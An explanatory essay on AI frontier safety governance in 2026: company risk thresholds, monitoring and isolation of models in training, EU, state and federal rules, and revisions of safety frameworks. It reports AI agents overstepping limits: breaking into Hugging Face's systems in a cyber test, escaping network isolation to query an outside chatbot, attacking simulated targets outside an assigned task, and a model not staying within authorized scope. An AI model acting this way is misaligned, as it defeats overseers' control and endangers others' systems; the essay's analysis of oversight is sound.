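Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the top of one of its scales. OpenAI began with a few days of internal tests in early August 2026, which indicated large advances in programming and cybersecurity. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that these tests, together with expert assessments, led the company to announce on 7 August that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities.

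OpenAI was already tightening security after agents in one of its cyber tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. Astra wasn't involved, but the finding of 7 August brought Astra's training and testing under the strictest requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold on 18 August, waiting for better-isolated systems. Safety and alignment work moved to those systems first. OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it was still holding back its largest planned run.

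OpenAI now monitored every use of Astra that involved tools. If the monitor detected a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerted the safety, security and research teams. The teams had 30 minutes to establish that the alarm was false, and if they couldn't, OpenAI expected them to pause the activity. This applies the same precautionary rule to a single incident. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

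On 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better* describes some of the results. With its production safeguards off, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. A perfect score shows that the test has become too easy, so it matters more that Astra also beat Sol on flaws that researchers disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra is unlikely to have memorized those answers, because its training data ended in April.

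Astra also found two previously unknown flaws during testing and used them in attacks. In tests led by experts, it broke into a well-protected browser. These results are strong signs of the ability that OpenAI was worried about, but they don't by themselves show that Astra met the Critical threshold, which refers to many well-protected systems. OpenAI must also have relied on other evidence or on judgment.

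Two days later, OpenAI began releasing the model, first to a limited set of organizations. Paying ChatGPT subscribers were to follow within days. The general version helps with defensive work such as checking code for flaws, but refuses more advanced requests, including writing code to demonstrate an attack. OpenAI initially gave the strongest cyber functions only to a group of testers and planned to extend them to defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, later reported that an early version without OpenAI's cyber filters sometimes attacked simulated targets outside its assigned task.

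A model can be above a threshold and still meet the acceptance criterion, so OpenAI did not contradict itself by releasing Astra two days after giving it the highest danger rating. But the public can check OpenAI's rating of Astra's abilities more easily than its judgment that the safeguards were good enough. The refusal rates OpenAI published don't show how much residual risk it accepted.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might also flag legitimate work as misuse and interrupt it, even when the work had nothing to do with cybersecurity. In ChatGPT, users might have to review the flagged action, while tasks run through OpenAI's API would stop.

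### GPT-6.1 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5

According to a Wall Street Journal story that Reuters relayed in September, OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope. In November OpenAI cited GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it had held back because the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

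OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra but held back GPT-6.1, and the reported problem with GPT-6.1 was its behavior. A capability threshold doesn't explain the different decisions, because Astra had already reached the highest cyber level and a more capable successor could not have moved higher. Behavior matters to the decision because OpenAI relies partly on a model's own reliability to prevent harm, and a model that exceeds its authority weakens that safeguard. Two models that reach the same threshold could therefore deserve different decisions.

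Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, reached the CB-1 threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons but not the CB-2 threshold for novel ones. Reaching CB-1 changed little because Anthropic already had ASL-3 protections. If the model had reached CB-2, Anthropic would have had to extend those protections to more uses.

The negative finding is also much harder to support. CB-2 concerns whether a model can do the work of one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, and testers can't measure that by asking it to develop 59 novel weapons and counting the successes. They have to use safer tasks that require some of the same skills, then argue about how well those tasks represent the real work. A reader of the decision needs to know whether Anthropic ruled the capability out or only failed to find convincing evidence of it. OpenAI's treatment of Astra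 in August shows how important that difference can be.

### Reviews that begin in training

Most early frameworks focused on the decision to release a model. By then, employees may have used it for months, and it may have had access to tools and networks during training. In November 2026, OpenAI described a process that divides a model's life into three stages and requires a safety review before the model moves from one to the next. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes the process in detail.

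| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections | Checks before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated systems with no live internet access | Isolation and monitoring | Tests of alignment and monitorability |
| Internal deployment | The internet, company messages, source code and internal systems | Alignment, misuse filters and monitoring | More safety tests, automated attacks, and outside testing of the most capable models |
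| External deployment | Whatever users connect it to | Alignment, misuse filters and later investigations | None, but OpenAI keeps looking for misuse |

The protections change because the model's access changes. During training, OpenAI doesn't trust the model to behave well, so it tries to make bad behavior harmless by cutting off internet access. It also has its strongest models try to escape from the isolated systems to test how secure they are. Employees can't do much useful work with an isolated model, so OpenAI has to remove most of this isolation at the second stage. It therefore needs evidence that the model is aligned before employees start using it, well before a public release.

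On 20 September 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run found a gap in the network's isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the run. If the alert was of the most serious kind, OpenAI exceeded the 30-minute limit it had announced in August by about two hours. It then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two independent barriers.

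OpenAI has since built a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. On its own, this would have saved little time in September, when most of the delay came before anyone stopped the run. The system now also stops the work automatically when it detects that a model has reached the internet, which is more relevant to that delay.

OpenAI says that at each stage it considers whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. It now applies this acceptance criterion much earlier than before, but hasn't said what score or level of risk would meet it. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review these determinations, so some could be made without its review.

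Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, soon proposed a similar rule for the whole industry. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass each agreed capability threshold. For the first threshold, they suggest focusing on whether developers can still monitor their models, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. Their proposal leaves open who would enforce the thresholds.

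## What makes a criterion binding

A criterion is binding if a breach has a consequence that the developer cannot waive alone. A company's promise not to release a model above some threshold doesn't meet this definition, because the managers who made the promise can grant an exception or rewrite it, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its pledge to pause. How firmly a criterion binds depends on who writes it, who checks it, what follows from a breach, and who can change it.

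| | Company policy | European Union | California and New York | US federal arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the criterion | The company | The company, within the Code's requirements | The company | Review: a government group, in secret. Accord: the companies |
| Who checks it | The company and any outsiders it invites | The AI Office | State officials, mostly from the company's own reports | Review: the same group, if the company takes part. Accord: an outside auditor |
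| What follows from a breach | Whatever the company decides | Fines, or limits on selling the model | Civil penalties | No published penalty |
| Who can change it | The company | The company, with a written explanation to the AI Office | The company, with published reasons | Review: the administration. Accord: the signatories |

Existing law therefore mostly holds companies to limits they chose themselves. Only the secret federal review may apply a limit someone else chose, and companies can decline to take part in it.

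### Article 55 and Commitment 4

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to providers (companies that put a model on the EU market) whose models are capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. These providers must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack. Article 55 doesn't define how much risk may remain afterwards.

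The Code of Practice is one voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. The experts who led its drafting call it a tool for meeting the Act's obligations, in a statement reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. Signatories can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, although under the AI Office's text, following it isn't conclusive evidence. A provider that declines to sign, as Meta did in July 2025, still has every duty in Article 55 and must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, considers the Code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

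Under Measure 4.1, part of the Code's commitment on risk acceptance (Commitment 4), a provider must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk it has identified. The tiers must be based on the model's capabilities, though the provider may add other measures, such as the model's tendency to misbehave. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached, so a company that used a scale like OpenAI's for these tiers would need to add one above Critical once a model like Astra reached that level.

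The provider then explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable, and why this method ensures that the risks are acceptable. When it applies the tiers to a model, it adds a safety margin to allow for errors and later changes.

For example, a provider might set biological tiers starting at scores of 50% and 80% on a set of laboratory problems. It decides that a model in the lower tier is acceptable with misuse filters, and one in the upper tier only if access is restricted to vetted researchers. A new model scores 72%. The provider adds ten points for abilities its testers may have missed, which brings the score to 82%. The model therefore belongs in the upper tier, and the provider can't release it to the public with filters alone.

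Under Measure 4.2, a provider may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they aren't, or if the provider can foresee that they soon won't be, it has to act before going further. It can keep the model off the market or restrict access to it, add safeguards, and then repeat the assessment from the beginning.

These rules are stricter than most company frameworks because they cover the overall risk and apply during development. But the provider needs to complete a full assessment only before it puts the model on the market. During training it can rely on lighter tests, such as automated ones, at points it chooses in advance. The Code requires the tiers to be measurable, but it doesn't require a provider to quantify the risk that a model in each tier poses. The provider can express its estimate in words such as "moderate"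 or "critical".

Under the Code, a provider can replace tiers with a different criterion if tiers don't suit a risk, unless it is one of the four risks the Code names: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has no tiers for manipulation, so on a plain reading it falls short of Measure 4.1. There may be a good scientific reason for leaving them out, but the Code makes no exception for that.

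### The Commission's powers

The European Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act, it can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also ask a provider to mitigate a risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. For models that were on the market before August 2025, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

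The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is €1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of €50 billion, and €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. A provider risks a fine for breaching its duties, giving the Commission false information, denying it access to a model, or ignoring a request to restrict one. The Commission considers what the provider has promised under the Code when it sets the amount.

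The Commission can also make a provider's promise legally binding. Before it requests a measure, it may open a formal dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers steps that would deal with the risk, the Commission can issue a decision that makes them binding. A provider that promised to limit a model to a group of vetted researchers could then no longer open it to everyone by changing its own policy.

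### Fixing the tiers in advance

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argued that a company should commit to a limit before it has a finished model it wants to sell. The Code only partly achieves this. It requires a provider to confirm its framework at least two weeks before putting the model on the market, but by then the provider has usually finished most of its tests. A company writing its first framework could therefore look at the scores and set its tiers just above them.

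An established provider would have to change its existing framework to change a threshold. It must give each new version a number, a date and a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed, and send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. It doesn't need the Office's approval before using the new version. A company could therefore raise a tier's threshold from 80% to 90% the week after its model scored 85%, but it would have to explain the change to the Office, which will also receive the model's test results.

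Other parts of the Code make such a change harder to explain. For each risk with tiers, the provider must estimate in its framework when a model will exceed the highest tier its models have reached so far. A provider that predicted in January that a model would reach the next tier in the autumn would struggle to claim then that the score was a surprise. At least once a year, the provider must also review whether its framework is adequate and record any failure to follow it.

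These provisions do little to constrain where the provider first sets the tier. A competitor could set its upper tier at 95% on the same laboratory problems and release the same model, with filters, to everyone. The Code requires "appropriate" tiers and a justification, but no particular score or probability of harm. Providers can choose lenient criteria early and still comply with the rule against adjusting them at release.

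Fixed criteria still help because they give the AI Office something definite to challenge. The Office can compare the tiers that several companies set for the same danger and press the most lenient company to defend its choice. If the Office is not persuaded, it can treat the company's mitigation as inadequate under Article 55. Whether the limits are strict enough therefore depends on how willing the Office is to reject a weak justification. Outsiders will find this hard to judge because companies only have to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports.

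### State laws and a company's own words

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*, the bill also requires companies to disclose risk analyses, report safety incidents within 15 days, share internal assessments with the state in confidence and protect whistleblowers.

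SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's control. These figures determine which dangers a developer's framework has to cover, but the law sets no limit on how likely those dangers may be. A framework that accepted a one-in-ten chance of an incident with 60 deaths would not exceed any maximum in SB 53.

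Under California's SB 53, a developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. The law therefore binds a developer to its framework only until the developer changes it.

This gives companies a reason to commit to as little as possible. A developer that promises to block 99% of dangerous requests violates its framework if it blocks 98%, while one that promises "appropriate safeguards" is much less likely to be penalized, even if it blocks far fewer. The AI newsletter thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI also has both a Frontier Governance Framework and a Preparedness Framework.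 A reader who finds a firm commitment in the better-known policy can't assume that California could enforce it. Companies may have good reasons for keeping two documents, since the legal definitions differ from their own.

New York came closer to limiting risk. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Courts would have had to decide what was unreasonable, much as they do in lawsuits over dangerous products. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's, including its threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The final Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it and report safety incidents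 within 72 hours. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois has its own law, SB 315. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that Democrats in Congress have largely resisted efforts to weaken the safeguards in all three states.

### Federal review and the White House accord

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a system in which developers give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary, because an executive order can't impose new duties on companies unless a law already authorizes them. The White House later decided to keep the system's design secret. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*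 (De Mooy, 2026) explains that a developer can't tell which abilities will bring its model under review or what counts as a bad result.

The federal government has nevertheless stopped frontier models. That summer it used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's models for 19 days, and OpenAI spent two weeks releasing GPT-5.6 only to a limited group. Anthropic could not waive the order, but there was no published criterion it could have met to avoid it. Companies that depended on Anthropic's models lost access without warning.

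De Mooy argues that the government could publish its thresholds and keep its tests classified. It did this for decades with encryption. Its export rules listed the key length that required a license, so companies knew their obligations without seeing how the government assessed the technology. She also proposes giving developers a written explanation of each decision and a right of appeal to another authority.

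De Mooy would set a maximum length for the review, after which the developer could release the model unless the government named a legal power to restrict it further. This protects companies from indefinite delay, but tests of dangerous abilities often end without a clear answer, and a model with an unclear result would normally go on sale. Under the EU's Code, the provider may not proceed until it has determined that the risk is acceptable, and it must allow a margin for doubt. The Code is more cautious about unclear results, although it leaves the decision to a company that wants to sell the model.

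On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The companies agreed to maintain internal controls, hire an external auditor and set up a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force. A bad audit might put some pressure on a company by embarrassing it or alarming its investors, but the company can decide how to respond.

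### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. To block a model, the Department of Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., and no other agency could suspend development or use.

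The harm figures match California's, but under this draft they would help decide whether a model stays on the market. The word "imminent" makes the test very hard to meet. In the worked example, the unprotected model adds 0.04 mass-casualty attacks a year, 400 times the limit, but the chance of an additional attack in any given month is only about one in 300. A judge could reasonably conclude that no attack was imminent, and the model would stay available. The draft would work best against a model that was already being used to prepare an attack or had escaped.

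Anthropic confirmed the draft. Its spokesperson said the bill would let the federal government "block or deter dangerous deployments", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The bill implements a policy proposal that Anthropic published in June. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), that proposal covered only companies that develop very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion.

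Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's leaked draft AI bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which House members had introduced that summer (quoted by thezvi in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*). The FRONTIER Act gives the government strong powers to write detailed rules and to shut a model down in an emergency, while Anthropic's draft gives it almost no power to write rules and a weaker shutdown power. Bullock acknowledged that someone who takes safety seriously might still limit those powers if they feared that a president would use them against a company he disliked.

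Anthropic had an obvious reason to fear political abuse after the shutdown in June. But requiring a judge's approval and requiring an imminent risk are separate safeguards. Congress could guard against political abuse by requiring a judge's approval and still let the judge suspend a model for exceeding a much lower limit. The "imminent" requirement protects companies from restrictions that have nothing to do with politics.

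The draft would also override state and local rules on risk disclosure, third-party audits and incident reporting. In June, Anthropic had written that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". Critics, including thezvi, think the draft is too weak to justify overriding state rules. California can already penalize a company for breaking its own framework, even if no one is in imminent danger.

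### What an auditor can enforce

Almost every proposal includes independent audits, but what the auditors assess can differ. An auditor who checks whether a company followed its framework will catch broken promises, but will also pass a company that follows a lenient framework. An auditor who judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable needs a standard to apply. If nobody has set one, the result is a professional opinion, which can still be useful but which the company can reject without breaking any rule.

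Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess each company and its models periodically. If they found an imminent risk of the kind listed in the bill, they would have to tell the department within 72 hours, so the company couldn't keep the finding to itself. Bullock considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act in two respects, its ongoing audits and its stronger rules on auditors' access to information. However, a model might be very dangerous without posing an "imminent" risk, and evaluators would have no comparable duty to report it.

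Companies could pay their evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. This rule prevents an obvious bribe, but an evaluator that finds too many faults still may not get another contract. Congress could reduce this pressure by letting the Commerce Department assign evaluators, or by requiring a company to give the department a reason for replacing one.

Outside evaluators' access is another difficulty. According to thezvi, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has fully delivered the "employee-like access" it promised them. Even a company with nothing to hide about safety has trade secrets to protect, and giving outsiders wide access is costly and inconvenient. If the law required access, a company could no longer offer less whenever it became awkward, but the law would also need to set rules on secrecy.

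The EU's Code provides for an outside check that doesn't depend on a contract with an auditor. After release, a provider must normally give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of its model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, along with any written reasoning the model produces. The provider chooses the criteria for selecting evaluators, but it may not retaliate against those who follow the rules, and it can usually delay publication of their findings for no more than 30 business days.

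### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November, six weeks after the draft bill leaked, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for much stronger legislation. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that companies should slow AI development enough to make it safe, but that stopping it is neither feasible nor desirable. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) details his five principles.

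- **Risk assessment.** Companies would have to assess risk when they start training a frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as at release. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** A government body or an approved third party would test models and audit companies. Authorities could block a model's release, training or internal use if it posed an unacceptable risk to society.
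- **Embedded evaluators.** Independent evaluators would have access close to that of employees.
- **A speed limit.** A company would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and a regulator could extend the wait.
- **Standards tied to capability.** Once a model reached a given level of ability, authorities could block its training or deployment if it didn't meet the safety and security standards for that level.

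The last principle would turn the thresholds in company frameworks into something like a licensing rule. A company would have to meet the standard, and a regulator could stop it if it didn't. The draft bill would instead require the government to show an imminent danger. The outline also covers training and internal use without requiring imminent danger. Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and he opposes weakening companies' liability for harm they cause through carelessness, even when they complied with the rules. But he leaves open how much risk is "unacceptable" and which abilities would trigger which standards.

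The speed limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly improve their own design and training without human involvement. Even if each model could build its successor instantly, a 60-day wait would allow at most about six generations a year, and a 90-day wait would allow four. The rule limits how often models can improve but not how much they improve each time. It would also apply only to models with substantially greater abilities, so a regulator would need a way to stop a company from dividing a large improvement into several small ones.

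Anthropic has begun a trial of a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it won't use the model for research meant to make the next generation more capable, but may use it for safety and security research once it has judged that internal use is safe. Two-week waits would allow about 26 generations a year, so the trial does little to limit the speed of development, though it gives researchers time to study a new model before relying on it.

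Anthropic also moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January 2027. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. The company wants to use the delay of at least six weeks to protect its model weights better and improve alignment. It moved dozens of technical employees to this work, and more than 100 others are due to follow. Smaller research projects continue. If the improvements are insufficient in January, Anthropic will wait longer. According to InfoCom, Anthropic said the decision had nothing to do with any security incident.

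A six-week delay puts a company at a disadvantage in a close race, so it is evidence that Anthropic means some of what it says. But Anthropic decided on the delay, will judge whether the improvements are sufficient, and can start training whenever it likes. The delay shows what complying with the fifth principle might look like, but it doesn't make the principle binding on anyone.

Common Dreams, a progressive news site, collected several replies. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, thought the waiting periods were too short and said nothing in the proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Bullock agreed with many of the proposals but said the only federal bill Anthropic had supported was its own October draft, which contained very little of what they call for. He expects the company to keep opposing strong laws and said it would be easy to test this by writing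 a bill that follows the essay and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, objected to approving models one at a time. They argued that because scientists and regulators don't know how to reliably measure how dangerous a model will be, companies would continue as before with "a stamp of approval". This objection also applies to the EU's system, since fines don't make tests more accurate. The strength of the objection depends on who has the burden of proof when the evidence is unclear. Most uncertain models would pass if regulators had to prove danger, but if companies had to prove safety, most would fail, and approving models individually would come close to the pause that Amodei rejects.

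The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed by Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until Congress passed comprehensive rules. Under a ban, regulators would not have to estimate each system's remaining risk, but they would still need a test for whether a system surpasses human intellectual abilities.

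### A shared limit based on perplexity

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. They ask companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before each capability threshold, and they call for limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. They argue for these limits because even a perfectly aligned system might be impossible to control if people could no longer understand it.

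The proposed thresholds are based mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to the token that comes next. Log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities, so a lower score means better predictions. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued for this measure on 22 November in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which included scores for its own models.

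| Log-perplexity | Model or stage | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation | 37% |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4, useful step-by-step reasoning | 40% |
| About 0.76 | A recent model that solved open problems in mathematics | 47% |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Where Pachocki expects the next major abilities | About 50% |

The percentages assume natural logarithms, the usual choice, and a geometric average. Small changes in the score accompanied large changes in what the models could do. Nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which score, and Pachocki doesn't know which will appear next. He sees this as a reason to use a general measure, because developers may not be testing for the right danger. He proposes that companies agree not to pass a certain score until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI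 behavior. One candidate for that milestone is a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

This criterion would be more exact than most in company frameworks, and companies would be agreeing to it before anyone had built the models it covers. But perplexity measures only part of what makes a model capable. Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning greatly improves a model's abilities without improving its score. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would have permitted nearly everything OpenAI achieved in that time. A METR employee, speaking personally, still considered perplexity a much better basis for a limit than computing power, because companies now gain so much from using their computers more efficiently.

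The scores also depend on the text being scored. OpenAI used its internal code, which outsiders don't have. In PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Microsoft's AI chief objects that scores from different companies aren't directly comparable. The article also reports that Pachocki didn't set a first limit or a date. Google DeepMind researchers replied that a low score doesn't prove that a model is accurate.

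A regulator could solve some of these problems by running every company's model on the same unpublished text and dividing the total prediction error by the number of characters instead of tokens, because companies split text into tokens differently. Differences in training data would still affect the results, since a model trained mostly on code will predict code better. No text is perfectly predictable, so the error can't reach zero, and nobody knows the lowest possible value. As models approach it, each further reduction may bring a larger gain in ability, so equally spaced limits would allow increasingly large gains between them.

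## Changing thresholds, and telling a stricter rule from a new label

Large developers often rewrite their own frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the company's ninth version since September 2023 and its fifth since February 2026. Companies tend to present a revision as a clarification, while critics tend to see it as a retreat. Readers can seldom tell from the announcement which description is right, because a company can lower a threshold and weaken the measures it triggers in the same document.

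### A test for any revision

A reader can test a revision by applying the old and new texts to the same model and comparing what each requires, by when, and who may waive it. If all three are the same, the company has changed only the label.

Suppose a framework puts any model that scores above 50% on a set of laboratory problems at "Level 3". Before release, such a model needs misuse filters that an outside team has tried and failed to break, and only the board can grant an exception. The company then lowers the threshold to 40%, renames the level "Severe", and requires "appropriate safeguards" as judged by the chief executive. It can truthfully announce a stricter threshold, and the new rule is stricter for a model that scores 45%, which previously needed no safeguards. But a model that scores 60% no longer needs filters that an outside team has failed to break, only safeguards that the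 chief executive considers appropriate.

The result therefore depends on the model chosen. Many models get the same treatment under both texts, so it is best to pick one that doesn't, ideally one similar to what the company is about to build. Where a text uses a vague term, such as "appropriate" safeguards, the fair comparison is between the minimums that each version requires, since a company can always do more than it promised.

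### OpenAI's move from four grades to two levels

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced its four grades with two levels, High and Critical. This changed nothing for models in the old "low" or "medium" grade, which OpenAI could develop and deploy under either version. OpenAI also renamed its Preparedness Scorecard the "Capabilities Report", which changed only the label. At the same time it introduced a Safeguards Report, which adds a requirement to explain how it designed its safeguards and checked that they work.

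The comparison is harder for a model that gives novices real help with a known biological weapon. Under the 2023 text, OpenAI could deploy it only if safeguards brought its grade down to medium, which for weapons meant that it helped only experts. Since 2025, the safeguards have had to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI's leadership decides what counts as sufficient. OpenAI called the new requirements stronger, and they may be in practice, but they are harder for an outsider to check. Under the old text, an outsider could have compared the released model with the definition of "medium".

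Persuasion is a clearer case. Under the 2023 text, OpenAI could not release a model that it graded high for persuasion even with safeguards on. The 2025 text has no persuasion threshold. Whatever the merits of handling persuasion through usage rules, the revision removed a condition on release without adding an equivalent one.

The 2025 text also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

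OpenAI has been rewriting the framework again since August 2026. It still used the existing Critical threshold for Astra in September, and it doesn't appear to have published a replacement since. When it does, a reader could apply the new version to Astra and check whether it still requires safeguards during development.

### Google's additional levels

Google's Tracked Capability Levels, added in April 2026, are a stricter rule, at least for some models. When the framework had only Critical Capability Levels, a model that could help with attacks causing significant but not severe harm fell below all of them, and Google could accept its risk without estimating it. Such a model now reaches a tracked level, so Google has to assess the risk that remains.

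The new duty is fairly light, since it doesn't require a safety case and Google's own staff decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The change also doesn't affect models that had already reached a Critical Capability Level.

### How ASL-3 changed before anyone used it

Some of Anthropic's October 2024 revision was relabeling. "ASL" had referred to both models and safeguards, and the revision limited it to safeguards. Other parts changed the requirements. The 2023 text required ASL-3 safeguards for a model that showed early signs of being able to replicate itself. For the same model, the 2024 text called for more evaluation and faster preparation of stronger safeguards, but not the safeguards themselves.

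Anthropic said it had chosen the original trigger partly to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and had since concluded that self-replication at that level didn't require ASL-3. It also added a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI research. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* asked why the company had swapped a worrying ability for a much more dangerous one. The objection has some force, since a company that waits for a more dangerous ability will act later. But a model that can copy itself and do little else might not threaten anyone, in which case the 2023 trigger would have required costly safeguards for no benefit.

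In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to define each safety level, including the tests for it, before building models at the level below. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Anthropic would have needed warning tests for ASL-4 before training its first ASL-3 model under the old policy, but under the new one it could train and release that model and reconsider the thresholds at that point. The policy's changelog records the decision, but Anthropic's web page summarizing each revision includes only the new promise.

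Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* drew attention to the change in May, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that its policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. This was true, but the original promise had also covered the warning tests, which were still missing.

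The revision of 14 May 2025, version 2.2, came closest in time to the first use of ASL-3. Until then, the threats covered by the ASL-3 Security Standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a capable foreign government. The revision excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), in force since 31 March, would have required the company's security to stop a skilled employee from copying the weights of Claude Opus 4, unless a state was behind the theft. Version 2.2 removed that requirement. The standard became weaker but kept its name, so anyone who followed only the label would have missed the change.

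Anthropic described this as a minor revision of a footnote and gave two reasons. ASL-3 guards against large numbers of people getting an unprotected model, and Anthropic thought they were more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak than through theft. It also argued that few employees could steal the weights, so they added little risk.

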